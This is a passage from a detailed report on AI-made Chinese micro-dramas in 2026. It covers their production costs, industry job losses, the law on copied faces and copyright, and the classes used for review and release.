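| Filmed costume drama, 200,000 yuan | Whole production | 1,700–3,300 |
| Filmed costume drama, 800,000 yuan | Whole production | 8,000 |
| Filmed costume drama, 1.1 million yuan | Whole production | 11,000 |

The last two rows assume a running time of 100 minutes, and the row above them assumes episodes of one to two minutes. Xiong's drama costs 81% to 88% less than a filmed one costing 800,000 yuan, but only 25% to 50% less than Shangguan's.

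The model itself is cheap to use. HK01 put the price of a 30-second clip from Seedance 2.5 at about 40 yuan, or 80 yuan a minute. With three attempts at an ordinary shot and 20 at a battle shot, a finished minute would cost 240 yuan for ordinary scenes and 1,600 yuan for battles, if the editor used each chosen clip in full. But editors rarely use a whole clip. The AI director A Xi told Xinmin Weekly that a clip of ten-odd seconds may yield only one or two usable seconds.

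Costs like these can exceed what a client pays. Shi Yiyuan, a maker in Zhengzhou, accepted an order for comic-style drama at 400 yuan a minute. He had to keep regenerating shots because of faulty details, and compute for the first six episodes cost more than 800 yuan a minute, World Journal reported.

### How *Huo Qubing* became a 3,000-yuan hit

In early March 2026, Chinese media reported that three people had made *Huo Qubing* in 48 hours for under 3,000 yuan and that it had 500 million views. Some reports said it had 80 episodes. The director, Yang Hanhan, later corrected most of this.

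Yang had studied music and then Marxist theory, taught briefly at a college in Wuhan, and moved into online sales. Her first AI video, in early 2025, advertised hot dry noodles. She and four colleagues then spent a week adapting a ghost story. The team considered 30 ideas for the film that became *Huo Qubing*, and Yang chose the general partly because he had won his great victory and died so young. She wanted a two-minute film, but the planned shots produced eight or nine minutes of footage, which the team cut to less than five, according to World Journal.

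The 48 hours were spread over four days and counted only working time, not meals or sleep. Xinmin Weekly reported that the team generated 1,700 storyboard pictures and chose 95, or about one in 18. Three people did the core work, but they belonged to a team of nearly 20 that had already made more than a hundred short films.

Yang told interviewers that compute had cost "just over 2,000" yuan, and in a video on 7 March she stressed that the widely quoted 3,000 yuan excluded labour. Her price list gives a better idea of the full cost. She charges clients at least 6,000 yuan a minute for film work, so a film of four and a half minutes would cost at least 27,000 yuan, nine times the higher compute figure.

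Other people's films and claims were confused with Yang's. She made two versions, one just over four minutes long and the other just over six. Lianhe Zaobao reported that another director, Li Feng, made the 23-minute *Huo Qubing* for the Bilibili account Heima AIGC. Dividing 3,000 yuan by 23 minutes, which gives about 130 yuan a minute, therefore combines the cost of Yang's film with the length of Li's. According to HK01, Heima AIGC also denied having claimed a 3,000-yuan budget or 80 episodes.

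The figure of 80 episodes may have come from a statement about the industry in general. An early udn article on the film said that a team of four or five could finish 80 episodes in five days. *有片｜AI短劇《霍去病》播放破5億 導演：想開發成AI電影上院線* (吳, 2026) later credited Yang's team of three with making 80 episodes in five days.

The claim of 500 million views is also poorly supported. Yang said she had taken the number from Taiwan's EBC News and other media without checking it, and Xinmin Weekly called it a media error. The film was clearly popular, but no reliable count puts its audience in the hundreds of millions.

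360, whose Nano platform Yang had used for the film, had good reason to publicise the story because the false numbers were excellent advertising for its product, though this doesn't show that 360 invented them. etnet identified the company behind Yang's team as Shenzhen Yuanchuang Zhixun and traced its ownership to 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi. On 8 March, the day after Yang's correction, Zhou posted a video saying that AI could cut the cost of short drama a hundredfold. He said a new graduate with six months' training could make several episodes a day on Nano, but admitted that keeping characters and props consistent over 100 episodes was still difficult.

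Chen Xiufeng, who runs a studio in Shanghai, told Xinmin Weekly that clients had started asking why he needed several hundred thousand yuan for a drama when Yang's team could make one for 3,000.

### Why higher standards reduce the saving

A maker who wants better pictures has to reject more of them, and each rejection uses compute and somebody's time. The price of filming does not change. At 1,000 yuan a minute, a 100-minute AI drama costs 100,000 yuan and saves 88% compared with filming for 800,000. At 5,000 yuan a minute, the saving falls to 38%, and the AI drama costs more than twice as much as the one Shangguan filmed.

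AI hardly reduces some expenses, because a drama still needs a story, an editor and an audience. Chen Xiufeng said that promotion was the biggest cost, and that a drama with 10 million yuan in income might make only one or two million in profit after paying for advertising on Douyin. The makers of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* paid nothing for promotion, which was unusual and helped keep their costs low.

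The mythological series *Beyond Wukong* has much higher production standards than a typical micro-drama, yet Ren Xu of Mango TV told Zhang and Bai that it cost only an eighth to a tenth as much as a comparable top-grade filmed drama. The saving is so large because a top-grade filmed fantasy needs elaborate sets and years of work, so even an expensive AI production is cheap by comparison. Ren gave no amounts, and Mango TV owns both the series and the Lumecreate platform used to make it.

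People did most of the additional work on *Beyond Wukong*, and cheaper compute would not reduce the cost of their labour. The designers took ideas from old Chinese paintings, repeatedly revised the buildings and clothes, and had a professional history consultant check the pictures, according to 中华网's *AI长剧《后西游记》开播* (2026). Ren said that the asset library had largely solved character consistency, but that the model still struggled with subtext and small changes of emotion. The team divided long shots into shorter ones, and directors specified the emotion in each.

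The team can spread the cost of its designs over 30 planned episodes, or about 1,200 minutes of drama. A small team that makes one 100-minute drama and sets its next one in another dynasty gets much less use from each approved design.

### How makers are paid

Hongguo sells advertising and gives makers a share of the income, which depends mainly on how many people watch. The *Armed into the Song Dynasty* team receives each month's statement on the tenth working day of the following month. World Journal reported that members celebrate by sending one another small cash gifts in the group chat.

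Platforms used to reduce makers' risk by guaranteeing them a minimum payment even if few people watched, but many have stopped. According to 聯合新聞網, Wen Nan, who has worked in the industry for years, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that some ordinary short dramas once earned 800 to 1,000 yuan per 10,000 plays but might now earn 100.

Other reports give even lower rates. World Journal described an AI drama that earned 390,000 yuan from 160 million plays, about 24 yuan per 10,000. 世界新聞網's *日刷125分鐘…紅果短劇每日活躍用戶1.68億 輾壓騰訊等4大平台* (2026) said some makers received less than 20 yuan per 10,000, and sometimes less than 10. These figures suggest that a million plays can earn less than 3,000 yuan. They may cover different platforms and ways of counting a play, so they do not show a steady fall from 1,000 yuan per 10,000 plays to ten.

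Makers can also sell a drama outright or work to order. Huxiu reported that some AI short dramas in the overseas trade cost 30,000 to 50,000 yuan to make, while platforms had cut the price they would pay to 10,000 to 20,000 yuan. In March, however, People's Daily reported that Douyin's short-drama copyright centre was offering guarantees to well-rated AI dramas, both lifelike and animated, and paying the full adaptation fee for leading novels on Tomato.

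Owners of popular stories have done well. Huxiu reports that China Literature, a large web-novel company, earned more than 430 million yuan from short dramas and AI comic dramas. It can profit from several adaptations without knowing which will succeed.

### One hit in 200 titles

Huang Qiang, the Kunlun Tech executive, estimated that about 2,450 of the 490,000 micro-dramas released in the first nine months of 2026 became hits, Global Times reported. That is exactly 0.5%, so he may have multiplied the total by a rate instead of counting hits. The report did not define a hit, and the 490,000 included filmed dramas.

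DataEye's figures are clearer about what they count. They cover 221,900 AI titles, comic-style work included, that appeared on Douyin in the first half of the year:

| Plays | Titles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 million | 1,055 | 0.48% |
| At least 50 million | 2,886 | 1.3% |
| More than 10 million | Over 12,000 | 5.8% |

HK01's claim that 98.7% of titles failed to recover their costs is based on DataEye's approximate break-even point of 50 million plays. At 24 yuan per 10,000 plays, 50 million would bring in 120,000 yuan, about what Xiong's team spent on a drama. But a maker who spent 3,000 yuan would need only 1.25 million plays to break even, so many cheap titles that fell short of DataEye's break-even point may have made a small profit.

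If every title had a 0.5% chance of becoming a hit, a studio would need to make 200 titles on average to get one. At 100,000 yuan each, that would cost 20 million yuan. The chance of getting no hit from 200 titles would still be 37%. For a 90% chance of at least one hit, the studio would have to make about 460 titles, at a cost of 46 million yuan.

These sums only illustrate the risk. A team with a good novel and a following has a better chance than one copying last week's success, and most of the 490,000 titles probably cost well under 100,000 yuan. A drama can also make a profit without being a hit. But the example shows why no sensible studio would rely on one hit to pay for 199 failures. At 24 yuan per 10,000 plays, a drama with 100 million plays earns 240,000 yuan, far less than those failures would cost.

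HK01 reported that the 221,900 titles had 515.7 billion plays in total, or about 2.3 million each. At the same rate, the average title would earn about 5,600 yuan, or 23,000 at Wen's higher rate of 100 yuan per 10,000 plays. A typical title must earn much less, since the hits account for many of those plays.

Studios have responded by making more dramas, more cheaply. Xiaowan, a producer at Hengdian, told 温州网 that a filmed drama now costs at least 200,000 yuan, while an AI one can cost less than 10,000. She compared the choice to throwing one die or 20. At Sang Li's company, which moved from filming to AI, four people can make a drama in three days. The company produces 1,000 minutes a month, though her partner thought it needed to produce 10,000 to compete.

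Making more AI dramas to improve the odds of a hit has a weakness, because every studio can do the same. HK01 cited one team that made 11 AI dramas and received a total of 9.6 yuan from the platforms.

### What happened at Hengdian

The people who staged battles and court scenes lost much of their work after the Spring Festival in February. The best evidence is Hengdian's weekly notices of the crews filming there. Based on these notices, 温州网 reports that 82.5% fewer vertical dramas began shooting in the third quarter than a year earlier. Even in August, a fairly busy month, the weekly peak was 24 crews, compared with 106 in August 2025. In the last week of October there were 18.

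In June, Huxiu reported a similar fall, from 150 short-drama crews in August 2025 to 33 in May 2026. Its starting figure is higher, probably because it counted more broadly. All these numbers include modern stories, and nobody seems to have published a separate figure for costume drama.

The totals for longer periods are harder to interpret. Yicai's *AI冲击下的横店* (2026) reported 4,016 vertical-drama crews for all of 2025 and 1,499 for the first five months of 2026, and described this as a fall of at least half. That would mean about three-quarters of the 2025 crews arrived before June, which does not fit the busy August in the weekly notices. The monthly average fell only from 335 in 2025 to 300 in 2026. The two counts may differ in what they include, or a busy start to 2026 may hide part of the later fall.

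**Extras.** About 10,000 extras look for work at Hengdian each day and only about 800 find it, the Los Angeles Times reported in September, citing Chinese state media. The local actors' guild set minimum pay at 135 yuan for ten hours in late 2024, but by June extras in modern dramas were earning about 90 yuan a day, according to Huxiu. *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) reports that CCTV, the state broadcaster, found extras earning less than 100 yuan a day by July, and that pay had fallen by more than half for leading actors and by more than 80% on average for mid-tier ones.

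Extras have also lost work on dramas that still use cameras. The commentator Li Kanchai wrote that costume and war productions that once kept hundreds of extras waiting through the night now hire a dozen or so for the foreground and generate the rest. 自由娛樂 quoted his estimate that bookings for ordinary extras had fallen by 50% to 70%. The estimate is the closest there is to a measure of lost battle work, but Li gave no source for it.

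**Sets.** Since July, Hengdian has charged no rent for its more than 130 indoor studios or its modern outdoor sets. 温州网's report on the offer does not mention the palaces, but they are also quieter. Yicai's reporter found many empty studios at the Qin palace and the Ming and Qing palace complex, and Li Kangsheng's crew filmed on a set that had been unused for more than half a month.

Filming bases in other cities, which mostly served modern stories, had the same trouble. *China's Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI* (Ma, 2026) describes a visit to one in Xi'an where seven or eight crews had filmed at once in 2025. In March 2026 there were two, one of them a long-term client whose new contract gave it a discount of about 40%.

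**Costumes, props and horses.** Many suppliers turned to tourists for work. 鉅亨網's *AI短劇爆發！橫店演員剛走紅就無戲可拍* (2026) described make-up artists, costume workers and photographers who now sell visitors a period outfit and a photo session for 200 yuan to several thousand. A set builder called Lao Zhang took home-renovation jobs instead. Dramas made without cameras don't hire horses, but there seems to be no comparable information about horse suppliers.

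In August Hengdian itself began selling tourists the chance to star in a short drama, at 388 yuan including make-up. Customers re-enact scenes from *Empresses in the Palace* in the palaces where crews used to film. Yicai reported 70 to 80 orders on the busiest day of the October holiday, which at that price would bring in about 30,000 yuan, roughly a thirty-fifth of the cost of Li Kangsheng's drama. By November there were far fewer orders.

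### How much of the loss is due to AI

Hongguo stopped offering guarantees to small and medium-sized producers in January 2026, and live-action shoots fell by 75% as a result, according to 香港01's *紅果短劇傳15萬部劇恐下架兼封殺 霸總、拜金、重生題材全部叫停* (2026). Other reports attribute a fall of about the same size to AI, but the two causes cannot each account for all of it.

The guarantees ended in January, Seedance 2.0 became available to makers in February, and the shoots did not return after the Spring Festival, so the timing does not settle the question. DataEye's Liu Zun told Yicai that some of the live-action dramas released in April and May had been filmed earlier, so release figures lag behind the change.

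Television work was shrinking too. 世界新聞網's *整理包／紅果日活1.68億超越4大影音平台* (2026) reported that about 30% as many series began filming in 2026 as in 2025. In Global Times' *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (2026), Yin Jiaxuan, a micro-drama actor who now works mainly at tourist attractions, blamed reduced investment and platform policies as well as AI. Chen Yilong, the actor who licensed his face, estimated that many actors had lost over 60% of their work, partly because audiences had moved to shorter videos.

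Producers' next moves point more strongly to AI. Many stopped filming and switched to AI, whereas they would probably have made fewer dramas of every kind if the loss of guarantees had been the only problem. Fengxing, a Xi'an company that once filmed 106 dramas in a month, halted nearly all its live-action projects, shed more than 100 staff and moved most of the others to AI. Xiaowan's employer now has nearly 70% of its staff on AI drama.

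The two causes also reinforced each other. A guarantee made it safer to spend several hundred thousand yuan on a film shoot. Without it, a producer had more reason to split the same money among many cheap AI titles. The available figures cannot show how many shoots would have gone ahead if only one cause had been present.

### New jobs and stories nobody would have filmed

AI drama has also created work. A job fair in Chongqing offered more than 200 digital posts, including AI drama director and AI editor, with pay of up to 20,000 yuan a month, according to 中华网's *AI浪潮下真人剧怎样留观众 拥抱AI创作新生态* (2026). In Zhenjiang, an evening course on AI comic drama filled its 90 places in a day. Studios now employ "card drawers", whose whole job is to generate shots repeatedly and choose the best.

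Each AI-made title needs far fewer people than a filmed one. A filmed micro-drama with a crew of 60 to 90 and a shoot of five to ten days takes 300 to 900 person-days before editing. Xiong's drama took 100 person-days, and one of Sang Li's takes 12.

The effect on total employment is less certain because output has grown so much. 张 and colleagues estimated that micro-dramas provided about 690,000 direct jobs and 36.85 million working days in 2025. The 550,000 titles released in the first ten months of 2026 would provide as much work if they took an average of 67 working days each. Xiong's method would take longer than that and Sang Li's far less time, but nobody has published an average.

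Even if the total did not fall, much of the work would go to different people. An extra who can ride a horse may not know how to write prompts, and some film workers do not want to write them. Xiaowan expects she may have to move to AI production to keep her job, but told 温州网 she would rather be on a set with living people than at a computer all day.

Makers argue that many of their dramas took no work from anyone, because nobody would have paid to film them. Hu Hai, one of three people behind the AI mystery *The Inverse Zone*, said small teams had little chance of making ambitious live-action work (Li and Li, 2026, *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry*). The argument is convincing for *Huo Qubing* and *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, because neither Yang nor Zhang Hansheng could have hired enough extras for an army.

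It is weaker for palace intrigue, which small crews were still filming at Hengdian in 2025, because an AI version competes directly with their dramas for viewers and investment. Even an AI battle that nobody would have filmed can take viewers from filmed dramas. HK01 reported that the audience for AI drama grew from 120 million to 600 million in the first half of 2026, while filmed micro-dramas had 251 million viewers. Li Kangsheng, who made more than 70 filmed dramas in nine months of 2025, said investors follow the money and the audience. He expects to keep filming for as long as the work lasts.

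## Using faces, voices and designs lawfully

In the spring of 2026, actors, models and stylists began finding their faces in AI dramas they had taken no part in. Chinese law gives them a claim if the public can recognise them, and a Beijing court has rejected one producer's defence that the resemblance was a coincidence. Copyright law also affects which pictures a maker may copy and who owns the finished drama.

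### Why period characters look like famous actors

A video model might generate a real actor's likeness even if the prompt never mentions that actor. There are no photographs of the Song court, so most people picture it through actors, and they picture fictional characters the same way. For many Chinese viewers, Lin Daiyu, a character in the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, has the face of Chen Xiaoxu, who played her in the 1987 television series. A model that learned period dress partly from television stills could make the same connection. If a maker asked for a frail young lady in an old mansion, the model might generate someone who looks like Chen.

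Other resemblances are deliberate. Yang Chen, who produces AI dramas for overseas markets, said in an article carried by World Journal that people generated entirely by a model tend to look unreal. Makers therefore usually start from a real face, most often one found online. Photographs of people in hanfu, traditional Han Chinese dress, are especially convenient because one picture provides a matching face, hairstyle, make-up and robe. Once the maker approves the copied face as a reference image, it appears in every shot of that character.

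Many makers now blend faces instead of swapping them. According to HK01, they feed a person's proportions, moles and other features into a model and mix them with other faces. The result resembles the person but doesn't match them exactly, which helps it get past platform checks.

Costume and voice can strengthen a resemblance. *AI漫劇最常偷的5張女神臉！趙麗穎怒告紅果、趙露思鼻尖痣都被複製、虞書欣連聲音都中招* (張, 2026) described AI heroines who looked and sounded like the actress Yu Shuxin. Viewers noticed that some also dressed like her character in a costume series. Her studio said on 27 July that she had never licensed her face or voice for AI drama.

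### What the law protects

According to a 2023 case report in People's Daily, the Civil Code defines a portrait as an external image, in video, sculpture, painting or another medium, by which others can recognise a particular person. With some legal exceptions, nobody else may make, use or publish that image without the person's consent. Article 1019 forbids forging a likeness with information technology, and Article 1023 extends the rules on portraits to voices.

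On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first opinion on AI disputes, which guides lower courts in applying existing law. Article 4 supports claims against anyone who uses a person's name or portrait without consent to generate and publish a recognisable digital figure. It also supports claims against anyone who trains a system on a person's voice and imitates its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. If the digital figure is shown behaving badly enough to lower the person's standing, they can also sue for damage to reputation.

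Under article 994 of the Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue on that person's behalf. Other close relatives can sue only if none of these is alive. Nobody at the Song court has such a relative today, so no family could bring this claim over an AI-generated Emperor Huizong. Dramas about the war against Japan carry more risk, because some of the people they depict have living children. Prosecutors can also sue over insults to heroes and martyrs that harm the public interest.

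The copyright in a picture often belongs to someone other than the person shown in it. A photographer normally owns the copyright in a hanfu portrait, while the model has the right to her likeness, so a drama maker who copies the picture needs permission from both.

Anyone may adapt the eighteenth-century text of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, subject to the regulator's measures on reworking classics. The lawyer Liu Ruiyu said in World Journal's *「惡搞林妹妹」87版紅樓夢遭AI低俗二創 紅迷痛心* (2026) that copyright in the 1987 series lasts until the end of 2037. A maker can therefore use Daiyu's illness, poems and temper from the book but can't copy her appearance in the series.

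| What the maker copies | Who could object |
|---|---|
| A living person's recognisable face or voice | That person |
| A recently dead actor's face | Close relatives |
| A photograph of a hanfu model | The model and the copyright owner |
| Pictures from the 1987 series | The copyright owner, and the actors or their families |
| The text of an eighteenth-century novel | No owner of the economic rights |
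| A surviving Song painting | No copyright owner, though a modern photograph of it may have one |

The law on costumes is less clear. Nobody owns the cut of a Song official's robe, but a modern designer's original embroidery or headdress may qualify as a work of art. UDN reported the Copyright Society of China's opinion that AI-altered clips of *Empresses in the Palace* may infringe the right to adapt the series, because they usually keep the original characters' looks, voices, costumes and settings. There seems to be no published ruling on costume designs in an AI drama.

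Training a model on a protected character can also infringe copyright. Chambers' *Media & Entertainment 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a Shanghai case about LoRAs, small add-on models that enable a larger one to reproduce a particular subject. Someone had trained LoRAs on images of Medusa, a character in an animated series, and published the LoRAs. The court ruled that this infringed the owner's rights to copy the work and distribute it online. A Hangzhou court was more lenient about general training and refused to order an AI company to delete all its training data on the superhero Ultraman. Training a LoRA on stills of the 1987 Daiyu is much closer to the Shanghai case.

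### How a court decides whose face it is

The main ruling on an AI drama concerns the actress Dilraba Dilmurat. *Sau Dương Tử, Địch Lệ Nhiệt Ba thắng kiện*, in Phụ nữ và Gia đình, reports that two passages in a 44-episode micro-drama used her face. In a decision made public in March 2026, the Beijing Internet Court ordered two companies to apologise and pay compensation, and neither appealed.

The producer claimed that the likeness was accidental and that it had used no prompts about her. It blamed technical problems for being unable to show how it had made the character, according to the Ukrainian legal site Sud.ua, which cited China Daily. The court pointed to the strong resemblance and to comments from viewers who had identified the character as her. The second company, which showed the drama, said it had lawfully bought the distribution rights, but the court also held it liable because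 it had failed to check the content.

According to CNA's *Lights, camera, algorithm*, Judge Zhao Qi said that using a slightly altered version of someone's face still infringes their rights if the public can recognise them. Zhao's court had already applied a similar test to voices in April 2024, when it decided China's first case about an AI-generated voice in favour of the voice actor whose speech the software had imitated.

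An accidental resemblance does not automatically make a producer liable for damages, because the Supreme People's Court keeps the ordinary rule that liability depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Chambers explains that the court in Dilraba's case considered whether the producer knew or should have known that viewers would identify the face. This is easy to show for a film star but harder for a stranger whose photographs the producer may never have seen, although a copied photograph in the producer's files would be strong evidence.

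A court may find that a person is still identifiable after their face has been replaced. In the case People's Daily reported, an influencer surnamed Lin had posted a video of herself in hanfu and full period make-up, and a company turned it into a template that let paying users swap out her face. The court found that the remaining costume, gestures and setting still identified her, and ordered the company to apologise and pay compensation. In June 2024, however, the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite conclusion about likeness in a similar case, though it found that the company had misused the plaintiff's personal information. Chinese rulings do not bind later courts, so a maker who uses a hanfu photograph without permission and changes only the face cannot rely on the more lenient decision.

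The recognition test works better for famous people. Many of a star's fans will quickly name her in the comments, and in Global Times' *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse*, lawyer Li Yunkai says courts can consider such comments. Only a few friends may recognise a model with a small following. Blended faces make recognition even harder to prove, because the maker can say that the character resembles many people.

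### The disputes of 2026

The press had reported no court ruling in any of the four disputes below by early December.

*The Peach Blossom Hairpin* is a 72-episode costume drama about a disgraced maidservant who becomes a palace official. In late March a hanfu stylist known as Baicai recognised himself in Liu Da, a lecherous villain who wore the clothes and accessories from one of Baicai's photo shoots. The model Christine Li recognised herself in Liu Da's wife. She said in The Straits Times' *‘Clearly me’* that the makers had plainly used photographs she had taken two years earlier, and that she was horrified to see the character slap women and mistreat animals.

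The drama stayed online for several days while someone quietly replaced the disputed characters. Hongguo removed it on 3 April and suspended new uploads by its creator for 15 days. Hongguo said the creator had not given enough proof that its use of faces followed the rules, according to The Straits Times' *Outcry in China over AI images in drama series*. The producer did not confirm whether it had used the bloggers' photographs. On 6 April the actor Deng Wei's studio said the drama had used his face too, 田 reported in *紅果AI短劇大翻車！「10大咖藝人遭換臉盜用」拍低俗片 聯手震怒開告*.

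Baicai had trouble preserving evidence because his first screenshots lacked timestamps and links. By the time a lawyer explained the problem, Liu Da's face had been changed. Li sued, and a court heard her case in October. The platform submitted photographs of other models and argued that countless people look alike, HK01 reported. On 24 November Li complained about another drama, *Chou Hu* ("Ugly Fox"), whose villain had a mole in the same place as hers. The makers had not replied when HK01 published its report.

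Yi Yangqianxi, the actor and singer also known as Jackson Yee, complained about modern and fantasy stories and the use of his voice. Viewers had noticed a character who resembled him in *Midnight Bus*, an AI suspense drama. On 5 April his studio said he had never appeared in such dramas or licensed his likeness for them, and that it had hired lawyers. The platform removed *Midnight Bus* the same day. A day earlier, its customer service had said a drama might stay online if the maker corrected it and the rights holder took no further action, World Journal reported.

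Zhao Liying, who has starred in several well-known costume series, sued the company that runs the Hongguo app, that company's parent and a man surnamed Shi. She alleges that dramas on the app copied her face and that some used her photographs as covers. The Mentougou District People's Court in Beijing heard the case online on 10 November. ITHome noted that the court notice gave no amount and that the 810,000 yuan many reports say she wants may come from another case. VietNamNet reported in *Diễn viên Triệu Lệ Dĩnh khởi kiện loạt công ty* that Hongguo had not answered press questions.

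Her case could clarify how much a platform must check before release. Platforms usually say they only store what users upload, according to HK01's *趙麗穎慘遭AI「偷臉」拍短劇吸金 怒告平台索賠95萬追究相關責任* (2026). The ruling in Dilraba's case weakens that defence, but it concerned a company that had bought distribution rights. A court could reach a different decision about an app that receives thousands of dramas a day.

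In November, critics accused the makers of *Menghui Honglou*, an AI version of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, of using the features of 17 actors from the 1987 series. Reporters who watched it found that Daiyu, Baochai and other characters closely resembled the original cast, according to World Journal's *「紅樓夢」魔改成宅鬥爽文 AI劇盜用17演員肖像挨告*. In the new plot, Daiyu is reborn to take revenge, slaps her rival Baochai in the street and has her grandmother kneel before her.

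World Journal says Deng Jie, who played Wang Xifeng, and other actors have filed suits. Kenh14's *Triệu Lệ Dĩnh và 17 diễn viên khác đâm đơn kiện* says all 17 actors demanded the drama's removal, but also that some of them are dead, so their families would have to act for them. Tuổi Trẻ's *Phim ngắn AI sử dụng trái phép hình ảnh 17 diễn viên* reported that the producer's identity was still unconfirmed. None of these reports includes a reply from the makers, and the number of faces used and the number of plaintiffs are both uncertain.

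### Choosing a face

An invented face needs no licence, but the maker has to check that it doesn't match a real person's. The maker can run the portrait through an image search and ask several people whom it resembles, without naming the character. These checks should be repeated on finished clips, since a lead's face can turn into a celebrity's during generation. Hongguo also offers makers a free tool that checks material before release.

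The producer in Dilraba's case could not document its process. Yu Zehui, an adviser at a Beijing law firm, recommends keeping full creation records with trusted timestamps. For each face, a maker could save the prompts, reference images, model version and rejected designs. Saving these files takes little work if the team starts on the first day, and they are almost impossible to reconstruct later.

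Reusing one safe face in every drama can also prompt action from a platform. In October Hongguo announced action against 20,426 low-quality or repetitive dramas, and according to ITHome the targets included identical faces across different works.

A licensed face costs less than many makers suggest. Agencies have offered ordinary people 100 yuan for the use of their face in one named drama, 500 yuan for a year and 500 to 1,500 yuan for permanent use, according to World Journal. An extra said that buyers were offering 60 yuan for a few photographs and half an hour of signing papers. At 100 yuan each, faces for six main roles and 20 supporting ones would cost 2,600 yuan, about half as much as the compute for a whole drama. Industry workers told World Journal that compute cost about 5,000 yuan, which made separate licences for every role hardly feasible. Finding 26 people takes time, but a studio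 can reuse annual licences across several dramas.

A cheap licence can protect both sides poorly. Under article 1021 of the Civil Code, unclear terms about how the maker may use a portrait are interpreted in favour of the person shown. Article 1022 allows that person to end even a fixed-term licence early for a good reason. A model who agreed to play "a lady at court", for example, might reasonably object if the character turned out to be a poisoner. The contract should therefore specify the drama, the role, whether the character is a villain, and whether the maker may also copy the model's voice.

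Stars ask for more control. The actress Qi Wei licensed a digital double for an AI drama but kept the right to review the script and finished work, with a final veto. Chambers reports that the streaming company iQIYI had licences from more than 100 artists by April 2026, each limited to particular projects and roles. One agency pays performers a base fee plus a share of income. A famous face can attract viewers, but a star with a veto could block the release of a drama the maker has already paid for.

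Basing a character's face on a historical portrait costs almost nothing beyond research. No living person has rights to the faces, and the paintings are out of copyright. The *Armed into the Song Dynasty* team based its poet on a Song painting of ladies. The model may still fill in missing detail from a modern actor's face, so the maker has to check the result as they would an invented face.

Many familiar portraits of ancient people are modern and may still be in copyright. The textbook image of the fifth-century mathematician Zu Chongzhi, for example, is by Jiang Zhaohe, who died in 1986, so it is probably still protected. A maker who copies it in the belief that it is ancient may infringe that copyright.

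### What Hongguo's screening figures show

In a notice on 17 November, a week after the hearing in Zhao's case, Hongguo said that by October 2026 it had blocked, removed or repaired 43,992 works suspected of copying faces. It said it had stopped 99% of them in advance (ITHome, *红果短剧宣布专项治理肖像侵权，累计拦截、下架、修复作品 43992 部*, 2026).

The 43,992 works were only suspected of copying someone, and, as Unwire.hk pointed out, the total is not a count of dramas removed after viewers had seen them. The 99% is the share of the works Hongguo caught that it stopped before release, so it does not measure how many copied faces the platform missed. A platform that caught only half of all copies could publish the same percentage if it caught nearly all of those before release.

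Hongguo's complaint figures suggest that some infringing dramas got through. Since April it had received more than 1,500 complaints and found fairly clear infringement in about 60% of them, or roughly 900. But only about 440 of the 43,992 works, or 1%, were not stopped in advance. Both figures can be right if several people complained about the same drama. Hongguo did not explain how the figures relate, and it admitted that blended or altered faces had got past some of its checks.

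The free checking tool, available since August, had examined nearly 800,000 items and rejected more than 90,000, or about 11%. An item may be a single picture, so this does not mean that 11% of dramas used a stolen face. The NRTA's national count of 42,000 stolen-face or stolen-voice items is smaller than Hongguo's total, so the two must measure different things.

On 9 November Hongguo added a system for registering virtual characters before release. A maker can submit a person's written permission, a licence from the owner of an earlier work, or a copyright certificate. Registration helps show that the maker took care, but the platform warns that it does not guarantee the drama is free of infringement, Lianhe Zaobao reported.

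### Who owns an AI-made drama

A video model cannot own its output in China, because the Copyright Law recognises only people and organisations as authors. A person who uses a model can be an author if the result reflects their own creative choices.

The best-known case is *Li v. Liu* (2023). According to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026), the Beijing Internet Court held that Li was the author of a picture he had made with Stable Diffusion because he had chosen the model, written prompts for what to include and exclude, set the parameters and selected the final image. The same court protected images of virtual digital humans because they reflected a production team's choices of line, colour and character design. That reasoning could help a team protect an original character, such as a general or empress.

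Courts also want evidence of this work. In another case described by Chambers, the claimant had no original records of the creative process and could not generate the same output again. The court was not persuaded that the claimant's choices and changes showed originality. Repeating a prompt normally gives a different clip, so if the software displays the seed (the number that sets the random starting noise), the maker should save it with the prompt. An updated model may still give a different result.

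These rulings are about still pictures, and the Supreme People's Court's September opinion did not settle whether AI-generated content qualifies for copyright. A maker has a stronger claim to a drama than to a single clip. Someone who writes the script, designs the characters, rejects 19 versions of a charge and edits the twentieth into a battle has made many more recorded choices than someone who loads a novel into a platform and publishes the output. In either case, a script written by a person has its own copyright, and the novelist keeps the rights in the novel.

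Under article 17 of the Copyright Law, the producer owns the copyright in a film or television drama, while the writer and director keep the right to a credit. For other audiovisual works, the parties can agree on an owner; otherwise, the producer owns the work. In a team of six volunteers in six provinces, it may be unclear who the producer is. The members should sign an agreement before the first season earns any money. It should cover the asset library as well as the episodes, because a member who leaves may want to use a character elsewhere.

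## Review, labelling and release

Nobody may show a micro-drama in China until it has an official number, which viewers see at the start. A regulator issues the number for expensive dramas and sensitive subjects, and the platform issues it for the rest. Most AI historical dramas are cheap enough to get their number from the platform, but even the cheapest may need one from a regulator if the plot involves war, religion or ethnic conflict.

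### Which class a drama belongs to

The Measures on micro-drama development have applied nationally since 1 September 2026 (text in 新京报, *《微短剧发展管理办法》公布 9月1日起施行*, 2026). They sort dramas into three classes by budget and subject but leave the NRTA to set the budget thresholds. HK01 put these at 300,000 and 800,000 yuan.

| Class | Budget and subject | Who reviews it | What the maker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
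| One | 800,000 yuan or more, or any budget with a special subject | Provincial regulator or NRTA | Distribution licence |
| Two | 300,000 to 800,000 yuan, ordinary subject | Usually the provincial regulator | Approval document |
| Three | Under 300,000 yuan, ordinary subject | The platform | Programme number |

Articles 17 and 18 allow a provincial regulator to license dramas by companies in its area. The NRTA licenses dramas by companies that report to it directly, and can delegate that work too. HK01 also reported that the NRTA itself must license every class-one drama, but these articles don't require that.

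The same script can fall into different classes depending on how it is produced. A 100-minute costume drama filmed for 800,000 yuan is class one. An AI version would be class three at 1,000 yuan a minute (100,000 yuan in total) and class two at 5,000 yuan a minute (500,000 yuan).

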